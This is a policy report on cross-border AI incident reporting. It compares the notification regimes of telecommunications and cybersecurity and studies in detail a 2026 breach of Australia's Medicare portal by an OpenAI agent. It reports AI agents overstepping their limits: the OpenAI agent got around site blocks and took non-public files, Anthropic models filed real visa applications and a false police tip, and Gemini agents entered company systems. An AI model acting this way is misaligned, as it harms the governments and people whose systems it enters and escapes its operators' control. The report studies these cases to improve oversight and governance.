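# International Reporting of AI Incidents: Lessons from Telecommunications and Cybersecurity

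## What an incident reporting regime does

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, but the company first told the Australian agency in charge on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts these events from government emails.

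An incident reporting regime is meant to shorten delays of that kind. It sets rules for which failures someone must or may report, to whom and how soon, and for what the recipient may do with the report. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have worked under such rules for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares the regimes of nine American industries to see what AI could borrow. The rules for AI are new and mostly national. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, international bodies had called for AI incident reporting but had not put it into practice. This gap matters most for cross-border AI failures, meaning incidents whose cause, effects or needed response lie in more than one country.

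The telecommunications and cybersecurity fields have dealt with cross-border failures for much longer than the AI field has. Governments coordinate radio frequencies and satellite orbits and agree technical standards for networks through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. According to *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), the ITU also helps countries set up computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs, also called CERTs or CIRTs), which receive reports of attacks and help contain them.

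### Incidents, hazards and near misses

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm or unauthorised effects. Many official definitions cover only harm. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, an OECD paper (Perset and Aranda, 2024), lists four kinds of harm that an AI system may cause directly or indirectly: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment.

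The words "unauthorised effects" matter because an agent can enter a computer without permission, read files and leave without injuring anyone or breaking anything, and it is debatable whether that counts as harm to property. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that US federal guidance of October 2026 avoids this question by defining a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

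A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to an incident, and a near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. Wei and Heim classify them as incidents because they are events, and use "hazard" for a condition of the system, such as an agent having wider network access than its task needs. Two governments could therefore each publish a count of "AI incidents" and be counting different things.

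Near misses are worth collecting because they are common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same proportions, but if they do, a regime that collects only harmful events would miss most of the available evidence.

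### The path of a report

Every later stage of an incident reporting regime depends on someone first noticing the incident. Signs of an AI failure may lie with the developer, the cloud provider that runs the model or a firm that has built a product on it, and Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that none of them sees everything. Automated monitoring helps, but people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in the generative AI cloud services that Yan and colleagues studied. By Hoefer's account, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A reporting clock is the time allowed for a report together with the event that starts it. A clock that starts at discovery would not have shortened the two months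 before anyone at Anthropic knew.

The next step is classification, which means deciding whether the event meets the threshold for mandatory reporting. If the threshold is too low, the recipient gets too many trivial reports. If it is vague or badly drawn, companies can avoid reporting serious incidents. For example, some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach notification laws, and companies then gave no notice even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches, according to research by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite.

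Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote an eight-part test for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied it to ten cases. Five qualified for escalation and two for an alert. The other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, qualified for neither. The researchers also found a more general problem with thresholds that require confirmed harm, because a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but be unable to see what that person does afterwards. If classification fails, the incident remains an internal company matter. In public health, the International Health Regulations address this problem by making a single case of smallpox enough to trigger a notification.

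The first notice should be short and early. Wei and Heim suggest requiring companies to report severe incidents in phases, starting with a quick initial report that they later amend. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar approach in the European Commission's draft template, where early reports need only include what went wrong and the likely cause, and the definitive root cause can wait for the final report. Where the notice goes matters as much as when it arrives. In the United States, the Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then routes each to the right agency, so callers don't need to know which agency that is. If a notice arrives late or goes to the wrong office, the recipient loses time in which it could still have cut off access or saved its logs.

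To pass the warning abroad, an official in the country that received the notice must then recognise that another country is affected and know whom to call there. Governments therefore name a point of contact, an office kept ready to receive warnings from abroad and pass them on. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) generally requires a country to have a national reporting system before it applies to join the agency's international one. This lets national offices filter the reports they send to the agency. If nobody forwards the warning, the affected government must rely on the company's goodwill, journalists or its own logs to learn of the incident, and other countries that use the same AI system are not warned.

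Joint assessment means comparing reports held by several governments. Gomez and colleagues propose several tests, including whether an incident shares a root cause with earlier ones. They took the idea for this test from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires financial firms to add together related failures with the same cause. Without such a comparison, five countries could each receive one minor report of the same fault and close the case. Comparison also requires compatible records, and even dates can be ambiguous. The Commission's form has a field for an incident's "end date", which Sidhu and colleagues note could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

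Response often has to begin before any of this is complete. The developer halts the system, the victim fixes the vulnerability, and other possible victims check their own networks. Failure at this stage is the most frustrating kind because the damage continues even though everyone has the facts.

Investigators then need evidence that someone has preserved. The federal guidance that Hoefer describes calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, and stronger controls before a system resumes work. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, goes further and recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Without an independent investigation, the only account of a failure may be the company's own.

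The last stage is to share the lessons with other developers, who will otherwise repeat the mistake. This can fail even when many people report incidents, as it has in American cybersecurity. Wei and Heim count 22 federal agencies with at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which are duplicates, so the reported information is scattered and hard to combine.

### Who reports to whom

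*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that legal duties to report usually fall on businesses, while users and the public can report voluntarily. Businesses know more, and a regulator can penalise them. Legal duties also produce many reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, which are legally required to report, file 90% of the reports in the main US database for medical products.

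Users and the public see problems that companies miss, but they rarely report them to the government. In a European Commission poll of consumers who had a problem with a product, 81% had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. Much of the public record of AI incidents comes from news reports, which volunteers and the OECD collect in databases. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues for running mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting side by side. Its survey of other sectors found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

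A report from one government to another differs from a domestic report because the sending government usually has the facts second-hand, must decide how much of a company's confidential material to share, and may have diplomatic reasons to say less than it knows. A good domestic regime gives that government information to send but does not resolve these difficulties.

### Warning now and learning later

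An urgent warning has to name the affected system, specify what to block and give a telephone number, and it is useful even if half the facts are missing. A report meant for learning has to explain why the failure happened, which can take months to establish. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Those deadlines are reasonable for a notice but much too short for completing a complicated investigation.

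Warnings and learning reports also have different confidentiality needs. A warning may describe an unrepaired weakness, so it should go to few people, but it must identify the victim. A learning report should go to many people and can usually leave out names.

Reporting an incident can also expose whoever files the report to punishment. A candid report records what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer notes that this is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Wei and Heim conclude that few systems aim at both learning and accountability, because the two goals require opposite designs. Their main example of a learning system is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes identities from the reports. The aviation regulator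 cannot use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. This kind of limit on using a report against whoever filed it is called a safe harbour.

A safe harbour may not be enough on its own. The US railway regulator copied the aviation model, again with NASA in charge, and 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details, would behave more like airlines than like railways. Reporting for accountability also has benefits. Kesari found that compulsory reports of cyber incidents to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. These results suggest that a country needs both a safe-harbour channel and an accountability channel, and should keep them separate. India's AI governance guidelines move towards this with a national incident database in which a report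 carries no threat of penalty, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

### Voluntary and binding, for companies and for states

A company's duty to report an incident is separate from any duty a government has to warn other governments. California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If a model enters a foreign government's computers, the developer can comply with SB 53 even if the affected country is never told. Whether anyone in the United States must notify that country depends on other rules, if any exist.

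The International Health Regulations require states to notify the World Health Organization, and each state decides how its doctors and laboratories will supply the information.

Most of the recent law on AI concerns companies. The study of twenty jurisdictions found 27 operative provisions on reporting serious incidents, some of which borrow their deadline from an older regime for a particular sector. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent has broken out of a test environment. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) scores countries separately on whether they have an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and formal arrangements for sharing the reports. Separate scores are useful because a country may well require reporting without having arrangements to share what it receives.

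### How AI failures compare with outages and cyberattacks

AI failures resemble network outages and cyberattacks in several ways, so the reporting arrangements for those incidents are worth studying. AI failures spread faster than official correspondence. Many businesses depend on a few suppliers, so a fault in one widely used model can appear in thousands of products at once, much as a fault at a large network operator can disrupt many businesses. An AI system running in one country can also cause damage on a server in another.

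Unlike a cyber incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates in the AI system itself, according to the federal guidance. This is the main difference between them. In 2026 Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August, without anyone having attacked a system. Cyber defenders are used to opponents who hide, but in a control incident the responsible company is known, at least to itself, and can choose to report what happened. Criminal law also fits control incidents poorly. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US computer crime statute requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to provide when a system acted by itself.

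AI incidents also differ in who holds the evidence. Customers notice a network outage within minutes, and the victim of a cyberattack usually has its own logs to examine. When a developer's agent acts in unintended ways, the developer has the instructions, the record of the agent's actions and the means to rerun the test, while the victim may have only a few odd lines in a server log and no reason to suspect an AI system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes the same imbalance for researchers. Public databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered, but developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems.

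Engineers can often patch a security flaw, after which the warning is no longer needed. Wei and Heim note that AI safety failures are probabilistic and also harder to fix in the model itself. A government that receives a warning may therefore need to keep watching for the same behaviour long after the first case is closed.

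## The Medicare portal breach and who was told

On 23 November 2026 Katy Gallagher, Australia's minister for government services, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. Information Age arranged them into a timeline in Australian Eastern Standard Time. Together with public statements by OpenAI and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the timeline covers nearly every day between the break-in and the public announcement.

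### From the break-in to the announcement

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. At around 4 to 5am on 19 June, it turned to the Medicare statistics portal, which belongs to the agency Services Australia. It got around the site's blocks and retrieved public and non-public files. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Albanese dated the break-in to 18 June. The dates are compatible because it was still 18 June in the United States.

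OpenAI found the Medicare break-in while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, a search it began after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August. At 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an address for cybersecurity tips from the public.

Agency staff did not notice the email until 2.12pm on Friday, during a daily sweep of the inbox. They began checking the vulnerability on Monday 14 September and confirmed it on Tuesday with the help of penetration testers, specialists who probe systems for weaknesses. Services Australia notified the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, the same day. Gallagher heard at the end of that week. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator,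 the National Office of Cyber Security and the Australian AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. Albanese told the public on 24 September.

| Interval (2026, Australian time) | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record, 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days | OpenAI, and Services Australia if its own monitoring had caught the agent |
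| Internal record to email, 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email sent to email read, 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours | Services Australia |
| Email read to vulnerability confirmed, 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia |
| Confirmation to Prime Minister's office, 15 to 19 September | 4 days | Australian government |
| Prime Minister's office to public, 19 to 24 September | 5 days | Australian government |

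The first two lengths are limits because the documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August. The security team may have known some days earlier.

### Whose delays they were

The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed the government on day 83, and the government accounted for the other 14 days of delay. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting, gives OpenAI's delay as 84 days, but it counts from an American date to an Australian one.

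Services Australia shares some of the blame for the first 54 days, because it did not notice the agent even after the agent had run into repeated blocks and left a file on a government server. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed with a suggestion at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes security researcher Ax Sharma, who thought the main lesson was how slow both sides were to detect the incident. OpenAI was better placed to notice, though, because it had a record of everything the agent had done.

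OpenAI alone was responsible for the next 29 days of delay, which were the most dangerous. It knew about a security hole in a government server, but the people who could fix it did not, and anyone else who found the hole in those weeks could have used it. Repairs were under way by the next working day after Services Australia read the email, so the slow spread of the news through Canberra left the server less exposed than OpenAI's delay had.

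The government's handling still looks poor in places. A daily sweep should find any email within 24 hours, but this one went unread for more than 35. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security operations centre, yet the checks began only after the weekend. Some caution was reasonable, since a public tip-off address presumably attracts false alarms and an agency should confirm a vulnerability before it alerts the Prime Minister. But this email came from OpenAI's own security team, described what an OpenAI model had done and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. Services Australia could have replied the same afternoon. The Guardian reported, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, that the agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 11 days after reading the email.

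A meeting at a much higher level was also a missed chance to disclose the breach. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned the breach.

At the September press conference, a journalist asked Albanese how long the email had stayed in the public mailbox. He gave the date Services Australia notified the Cyber Security Centre, which was four days after staff had read the email. Australians got a fuller account of their government's delays two months later, from the tabled documents. Those documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. An affected government can therefore have its own reasons to delay disclosing an incident, even one it did not cause.

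### What the two sides agree on

OpenAI and the government agree on most of the facts. Both accept that the agent had no authorisation, that it reached non-public files and that the company should have spoken up sooner. They differ more on how to describe the agent's actions on the server and on what should follow.

OpenAI's email described a single small test file, which the model created and then read back. Albanese said Services Australia had told him that the agent wrote "files" to an internal server, and that investigators were looking into this further. The two accounts may describe the same event, if Albanese was using the plural loosely at his press conference. The difference matters because writing to a server is more serious than reading from it, since a file left behind can alter a system or give an intruder a way back in. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the model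 deleted anything or set up continuing access.

OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patient-level data, personal information or credentials. Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", and that the available evidence indicated no wider compromise of the agency's network. Both statements are plausible because the portal holds statistics, such as Medicare spending. But they rest on different evidence. OpenAI could examine the agent's record of its own actions, while the government had to reconstruct events from a server three months later, and the forensic investigation had only just begun.

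The number of affected sites is less clear. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) lists four bodies that OpenAI named: Services Australia, the Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. A week later, Information Age counted at least five federal and state websites that OpenAI's agents had taken data from. One body can run several sites, so both counts could be correct.

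The two sides also disagree about the choice of address. Albanese complained that OpenAI had written to "just the public mailbox", and said he had raised this frankly with Altman. In OpenAI's defence, the agency had set up that address to receive reports of security weaknesses, and an outside researcher who found the same hole would have used it. But OpenAI was disclosing that its own model had broken into a foreign government's server, and an inbox for tips from the public was a poor place for that report.

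Whether anyone committed a crime remains open. Kwon called the breaches accidental. The government sought urgent advice on whether the incident involved an offence and whether to refer it to the federal police.

### OpenAI's apology and its reasons for waiting

OpenAI's first public response was fairly defensive. In *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, Kobie (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said on 24 September that the company had notified the affected organisations and was giving them technical information. Four days later, OpenAI apologised for the access and its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It called the breach a new kind of cyber incident and offered to help Australia work out how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such events. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task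 force* (2026) adds that the company promised to set up its own Australian task force to help prevent further attacks. Albanese replied that OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

At the parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He said it had since learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information", and that it should make sure several parts of a government hear the news.

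The wish to get the facts straight does not justify a month of silence, although a hasty notice can be wrong and cause needless alarm. The five-paragraph email that finally arrived named the affected page, outlined the weakness and listed what the model had and had not done. Services Australia needed only the page and the weakness to start its repairs, and OpenAI could have sent the rest later.

*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) lists the changes that Kwon announced. OpenAI has promised to notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly. It is adding monitoring during training and re-examining its agents' tests back to November 2025. The company made these commitments itself and can revise them. By the time of the hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents,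 so the Medicare email was one of many.

### Australia's response

On the day he disclosed the breach, Albanese announced a taskforce to rapidly review whether existing processes could cope with cyber incidents caused by AI. His department led it, and the other members were the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Several of these bodies had been part of the slow notification chain in September, and Services Australia was helping to assess its own conduct. The government also referred the incident to parliament's joint committee on AI, a second, more independent forum for the inquiry.

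The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* covers the government's failings as well as the company's. It examines reporting obligations, criminal law, and how agencies escalate incidents and share information with one another.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) overstates the third recommendation in its headline. The recommendation, as quoted in the article, asks the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Such reporting would cover cyber incidents caused by agents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that an AI system's operators did not intend. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*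 (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. A developer that discovered a similar break-in today would have no new duty in Australia to report it.

The review also requested options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such laws generally make a company liable for lacking adequate precautions, so prosecutors do not have to show that anyone meant to break in.

The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and Albanese has said the breach will inform it. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting. Their support committed them to little, since nobody had yet proposed a deadline, a reporting threshold or a penalty.

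### Disclosures by Google and Anthropic

Agents from other developers also acted outside their intended limits in 2026, including Google's Gemini, which entered the systems of three companies. When the victims are private firms, a developer can warn each of them without any government finding out, and nobody outside the developer may realise the cases are connected.

If anyone noticed Anthropic's visa applications after the May filings, that did not prevent the August filings, which were also among the 20. Anthropic and the affected department were both American, so Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, did not have to send a notice abroad or deal with an unfamiliar bureaucracy.

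At the Sydney hearing, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. He said that if it had, it would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police gives some support to this claim, because the company told the police fairly soon after detecting it. But OpenAI's silence had already drawn public criticism by then, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would have behaved in August.

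### The failures a reporting regime would have had to prevent

Late detection accounted for the largest part of the delay, up to 54 of the 97 days. As with the Philadelphia tip, a reporting deadline that ran from discovery would not have shortened this period. To shorten it, a regime would have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run, or at least to review the records promptly. Searching afterwards is slow and expensive. In the autumn, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated processors.

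A deadline would have prevented the wait for a full investigation. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a 15-day deadline like California's, applied to notices to the affected government, would have required an email by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI actually sent one. A 24-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to tell Canberra four weeks earlier than it did. Either rule would have to allow an incomplete first notice, because otherwise companies would have a good excuse to keep investigating before reporting.

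OpenAI also had no known contact in the Australian government for this kind of news. The unread email accounts for only a day and a half of the delay, but the choice of inbox also led staff to handle the message as a possible vulnerability to validate. A developer that may have to warn a hundred organisations in many countries cannot be expected to work out the right office in each. Each government would have to name that office and make sure developers can find it.

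The government was at fault for the slow internal escalation, and no duty on OpenAI would have prevented it. The National Cyber Security Coordinator heard of the email eight days after staff read it, even though the Cyber Security Centre had known for four of those days. Australia could fix this without waiting for legislation by instructing agencies to tell the coordinator on the day a developer reports that its AI system has entered a government network. With that instruction in place, the coordinator would have known on 11 September.

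## How the ITU handles radio interference between countries

The ITU's procedure for radio interference is its closest equivalent to cross-border incident reporting. A faulty or hostile transmitter in one country can drown out a service in another. The Radio Regulations, a treaty dating from 1906, set out how the affected country complains and what the other country must do in response. The ITU's role in this area is better established than in cybersecurity or AI, where governments dispute whether it should have one.

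The procedure applies to harmful interference. *Interference Management Procedures* (2022), a guide from Egypt's telecoms regulator, NTRA, reproduces the official definition, which covers interference that endangers radio navigation or another safety service, or that seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts any radio service operating within the rules. The two milder categories are "permissible" interference, which stays within agreed numerical limits, and "accepted" interference, which exceeds those limits but has the consent of the governments concerned.

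A country can file a full complaint about interference that endangers a safety service, even if no harm results. For example, it can do so when a pilot loses satellite navigation on approach but lands safely by other means. Many definitions of an AI incident would class a comparable event as a near miss.

### The steps of a complaint

A complaint can involve three countries. Suppose a transmitter in a third country drowns out a British broadcast being received in Norway. Under the ITU's *Article 15 Interferences*, the part of the Radio Regulations that governs complaints, Norway informs Britain. Britain works out where the interference is coming from, asking Norway or others for more measurements if needed, and then contacts the government responsible for the interfering station. The ITU calls these national authorities "administrations", and each can name a central office to handle the correspondence.

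Governments can use a shorter process in urgent cases. If the disturbed receiver belongs to a safety service or is an earth station (a ground station that communicates with satellites), its government may directly contact the government responsible for the interference. Operators can also resolve the problem with each other if their governments agree.

Governments exchange the details on a standard form, ITU's *Report of harmful interference* (2020), which has 24 fields. Nine describe the interfering station, including its frequency, signal strength and location or bearing. Seven describe the station whose signal is disrupted, and eight cover the interference at the receiver and the action requested. The reporting government can skip any field it cannot fill, provided the other government has enough to investigate, so a country can complain before it knows who owns the transmitter.

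The government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it as soon as possible, by the quickest means available. Under Article 15, an acknowledgement is not an acceptance of responsibility, so governments have one less reason not to reply. If the interference affects distress, safety or flight frequencies, governments undertake to act "immediately" once they know of it. A government whose station is disturbing a safety service must also investigate promptly, fix the problem and respond "in a timely manner". Article 15 doesn't define any of these terms in days, so a slow government can argue that it is complying.

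If direct contact fails, the affected government can turn to the Radiocommunication Bureau, the ITU's technical office in Geneva. The government may send the details for information only or ask the Bureau to intervene. If it asks for intervention, it must provide the full facts and copies of the correspondence. According to the ITU, the Bureau then investigates the cause and sends its findings and recommendations to the governments involved. The Bureau can also ask monitoring stations in other countries to help find an unknown source in the shortwave bands, but it cannot order anyone to switch off a transmitter.

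Cases that the Bureau cannot resolve go to the Radio Regulations Board, which has twelve members. The Board schedules only three meetings a year, so an unanswered complaint about a safety service can wait months for a hearing. The Board can state that a government is breaking the rules, urge it to comply, tell the Bureau to arrange talks, and make the case public. It can also report the matter to the World Radiocommunication Conference, where member states revise the Regulations. The next conference is in 2027.

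### Why the procedure often works

The ITU keeps a register of the frequencies that countries have assigned to their stations and satellites. Other governments can comment or object before a new assignment takes effect. A country reporting interference can therefore point to a recognised right to use the frequency, and if the interference comes from a registered satellite, the country knows which government to contact.

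Keeping such a register accurate takes a lot of work. According to ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026), the Bureau was taking 14 months to publish requests for satellite coordination, although the limit was four. The Bureau also checks that registered satellites are still operating. According to ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026), China did not answer the Bureau's questions about the satellite BLMIT-1, even after two reminders, and the Board had the entry deleted in July 2026.

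Engineers can locate pirates and jammers even though their transmitters are not registered. A monitoring station measures the direction a signal comes from, and the source lies where the bearings from several stations cross. The affected country can then contact the government in charge of that territory. France used measurements of this kind to trace unauthorised transmissions through its Eutelsat 70B satellite to Iraq, and complained. Iraq acted on the complaint without acknowledging it, and the interference stopped on 27 February 2026, before the Board had discussed the case.

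Governments also have a practical reason to cooperate, since nearly all have services of their own to protect. Russia, the target of the most serious complaints of recent years, filed its own complaint in 2026, reporting that transmissions from Ukraine were disrupting its Yamal 402 satellite. The Board urged Ukraine to comply with the rules.

Talks can work even in a conflict zone. ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*, a public record of Board decisions, covers complaints from 2024 onward, first by Jordan and later by Egypt, about interference with satellite navigation. In March 2025 Israel said it had found no matching source on its territory. The Bureau brought the three countries together on 10 July. Israel then promised to jam signals only in response to an imminent and verifiable threat to life or critical infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes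 at a time. By November nobody had complained again. Keeping the ability to jam in an emergency probably made the deal easier for Israel to accept.

A fixed address for reports does not guarantee that anyone reads them. From October 2025, the Bureau's spam filter diverted Armenia's emails objecting to its neighbours' broadcasting plans, and the system deleted them after seven days. Armenia stopped getting acknowledgements, but it attributed this to a policy change or the end of the year and did not ask until February. Its objections therefore went unread for about four months, far longer than OpenAI's email sat in the Services Australia inbox. The Board agreed to treat them as having arrived on time.

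### What the Board cannot do

The Board has almost no means of enforcement. It can delete the entry of a satellite that nobody seems to be using, but it has found no power to suspend working satellites when the government that registered them breaks the rules. This came up in a dispute over Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. Iran has complained since 2023 that people are using Starlink terminals there without its authorisation. The Board concluded that Norway, which had registered the system, was not meeting its obligations. It urged Norway and the United States, which has since registered some of the satellites too, to have SpaceX switch the terminals off. The United States replied that the Board was exceeding its mandate. By July 2026 the Board had been considering the matter for more than three years without progress, although SpaceX can locate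 and disable the terminals remotely.

Countries also defy the ITU when no war or old enmity is involved. Italian FM radio stations, for example, have interfered with stations in neighbouring countries for years. In July 2026 the Board said it was deeply disappointed by Italy's lack of progress and rejected the idea that a European Commission case against Italy excused it from its ITU obligations.

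Measurements can also fail to settle a dispute. Britain complained that transmissions from China were disrupting BBC shortwave broadcasts, but China monitored the same frequencies and detected only the BBC. Both could have been right, because interference comes and goes and the two countries had listened at different times. An international monitoring campaign could have helped, but it requires at least three stations to listen simultaneously for three weeks, and the 2021 campaign detected interference on only about 70% of the frequencies monitored. Britain eventually checked the disputed frequency daily from 26 March 2026 and heard no interference.

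The most important gap concerns armed forces. Article 45 of the ITU Constitution forbids harmful interference by "all stations, whatever their purpose", but Article 48 leaves each country free to run its military radio installations as it likes. Under one of its clauses, No. 203, those installations should follow the rules against harmful interference as far as possible. Each defence ministry decides for itself what is possible, so compliance is voluntary in practice.

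### The complaints against Russia

The European complaints since 2024 have tested nearly every step of the procedure. Some concern interference with communications satellites, and the others concern satellite navigation systems such as GPS.

The satellite complaints became public first, on 2 July 2024, when the trade publication Space Intel Report reported that France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden had complained of multiple cases of interference, which the satellite operators Eutelsat and SES traced to Russia. By November 2025 French, Russian and Swedish delegations had met, according to the ITU list of documents for that month's Board meeting.

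The navigation complaints show more clearly how the procedure can stall. Interference with satellite navigation is either jamming, which drowns out the signal, or spoofing, which replaces it with a false one. Estonia's measurements pointed to Russian territory, and it reported several cases to Moscow. Its letter to the ITU, *harmful interferences to gnss system* (2024), records that Russia acknowledged the reports but gave "no substantive response", although it had a duty to act on them as well as acknowledge them.

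On 19 February 2025 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania sent the ITU a joint letter, a copy of which is in the document register of Estonia's technical regulator, Tarbijakaitse ja Tehnilise Järelevalve Amet (2025). The letter contained the kind of evidence the procedure was designed for. Estonia's monitoring station at Narva, on the Russian border, had detected two sources of interference in Russia's Leningrad region. Lithuania had traced interference to Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, and had received no reply from Moscow despite repeated attempts. In the area it monitors, Latvia counted 4,624 flights with more than ten navigation errors in September 2024 and 7,369 in January 2025, a rise of 59%. These figures do not show how many flights were in danger, because aircraft have other ways to navigate, but they show that the problem was large and growing.

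The Board took up the Baltic complaints at five consecutive meetings, from March 2025 to July 2026, and each time it urged Russia to act. In its strongest statement, in July 2025, the Board noted that Russia was deliberately causing the interference to protect its own infrastructure, and said that a war between two countries could not justify endangering lives in others. By then Finland had joined the complaint, and the interference was also reaching mobile phone networks.

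Russia gave its fullest recorded explanation at an online meeting with Lithuania on 12 March 2026, which the Bureau also attended. It said that it had investigated and that the interference came from measures to protect nuclear power stations and other sites against threats that rely on satellite navigation. It denied trying to disrupt its neighbours. It added that the source might be military installations operating under Article 48, and that it had taken steps to limit their effects. Lithuania answered that No. 203 still obliged Russia to prevent harmful interference.

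A Bureau official told the Board that nobody disputed where the interference came from, and the Board and Russia gave much the same reason for it. The remaining disagreement was over whether Russia's defence needs outweighed its neighbours' safety, which technical data could not resolve. The regulator Lithuania was talking to did not control the transmitters. Another authority set their power and duration, and Russia estimated that discussions between its ministries would take three to six months. The Board met later in March and again urged Russia to stop the interference immediately. Its decision did not mention Article 48, which left the scope of the exemption unsettled.

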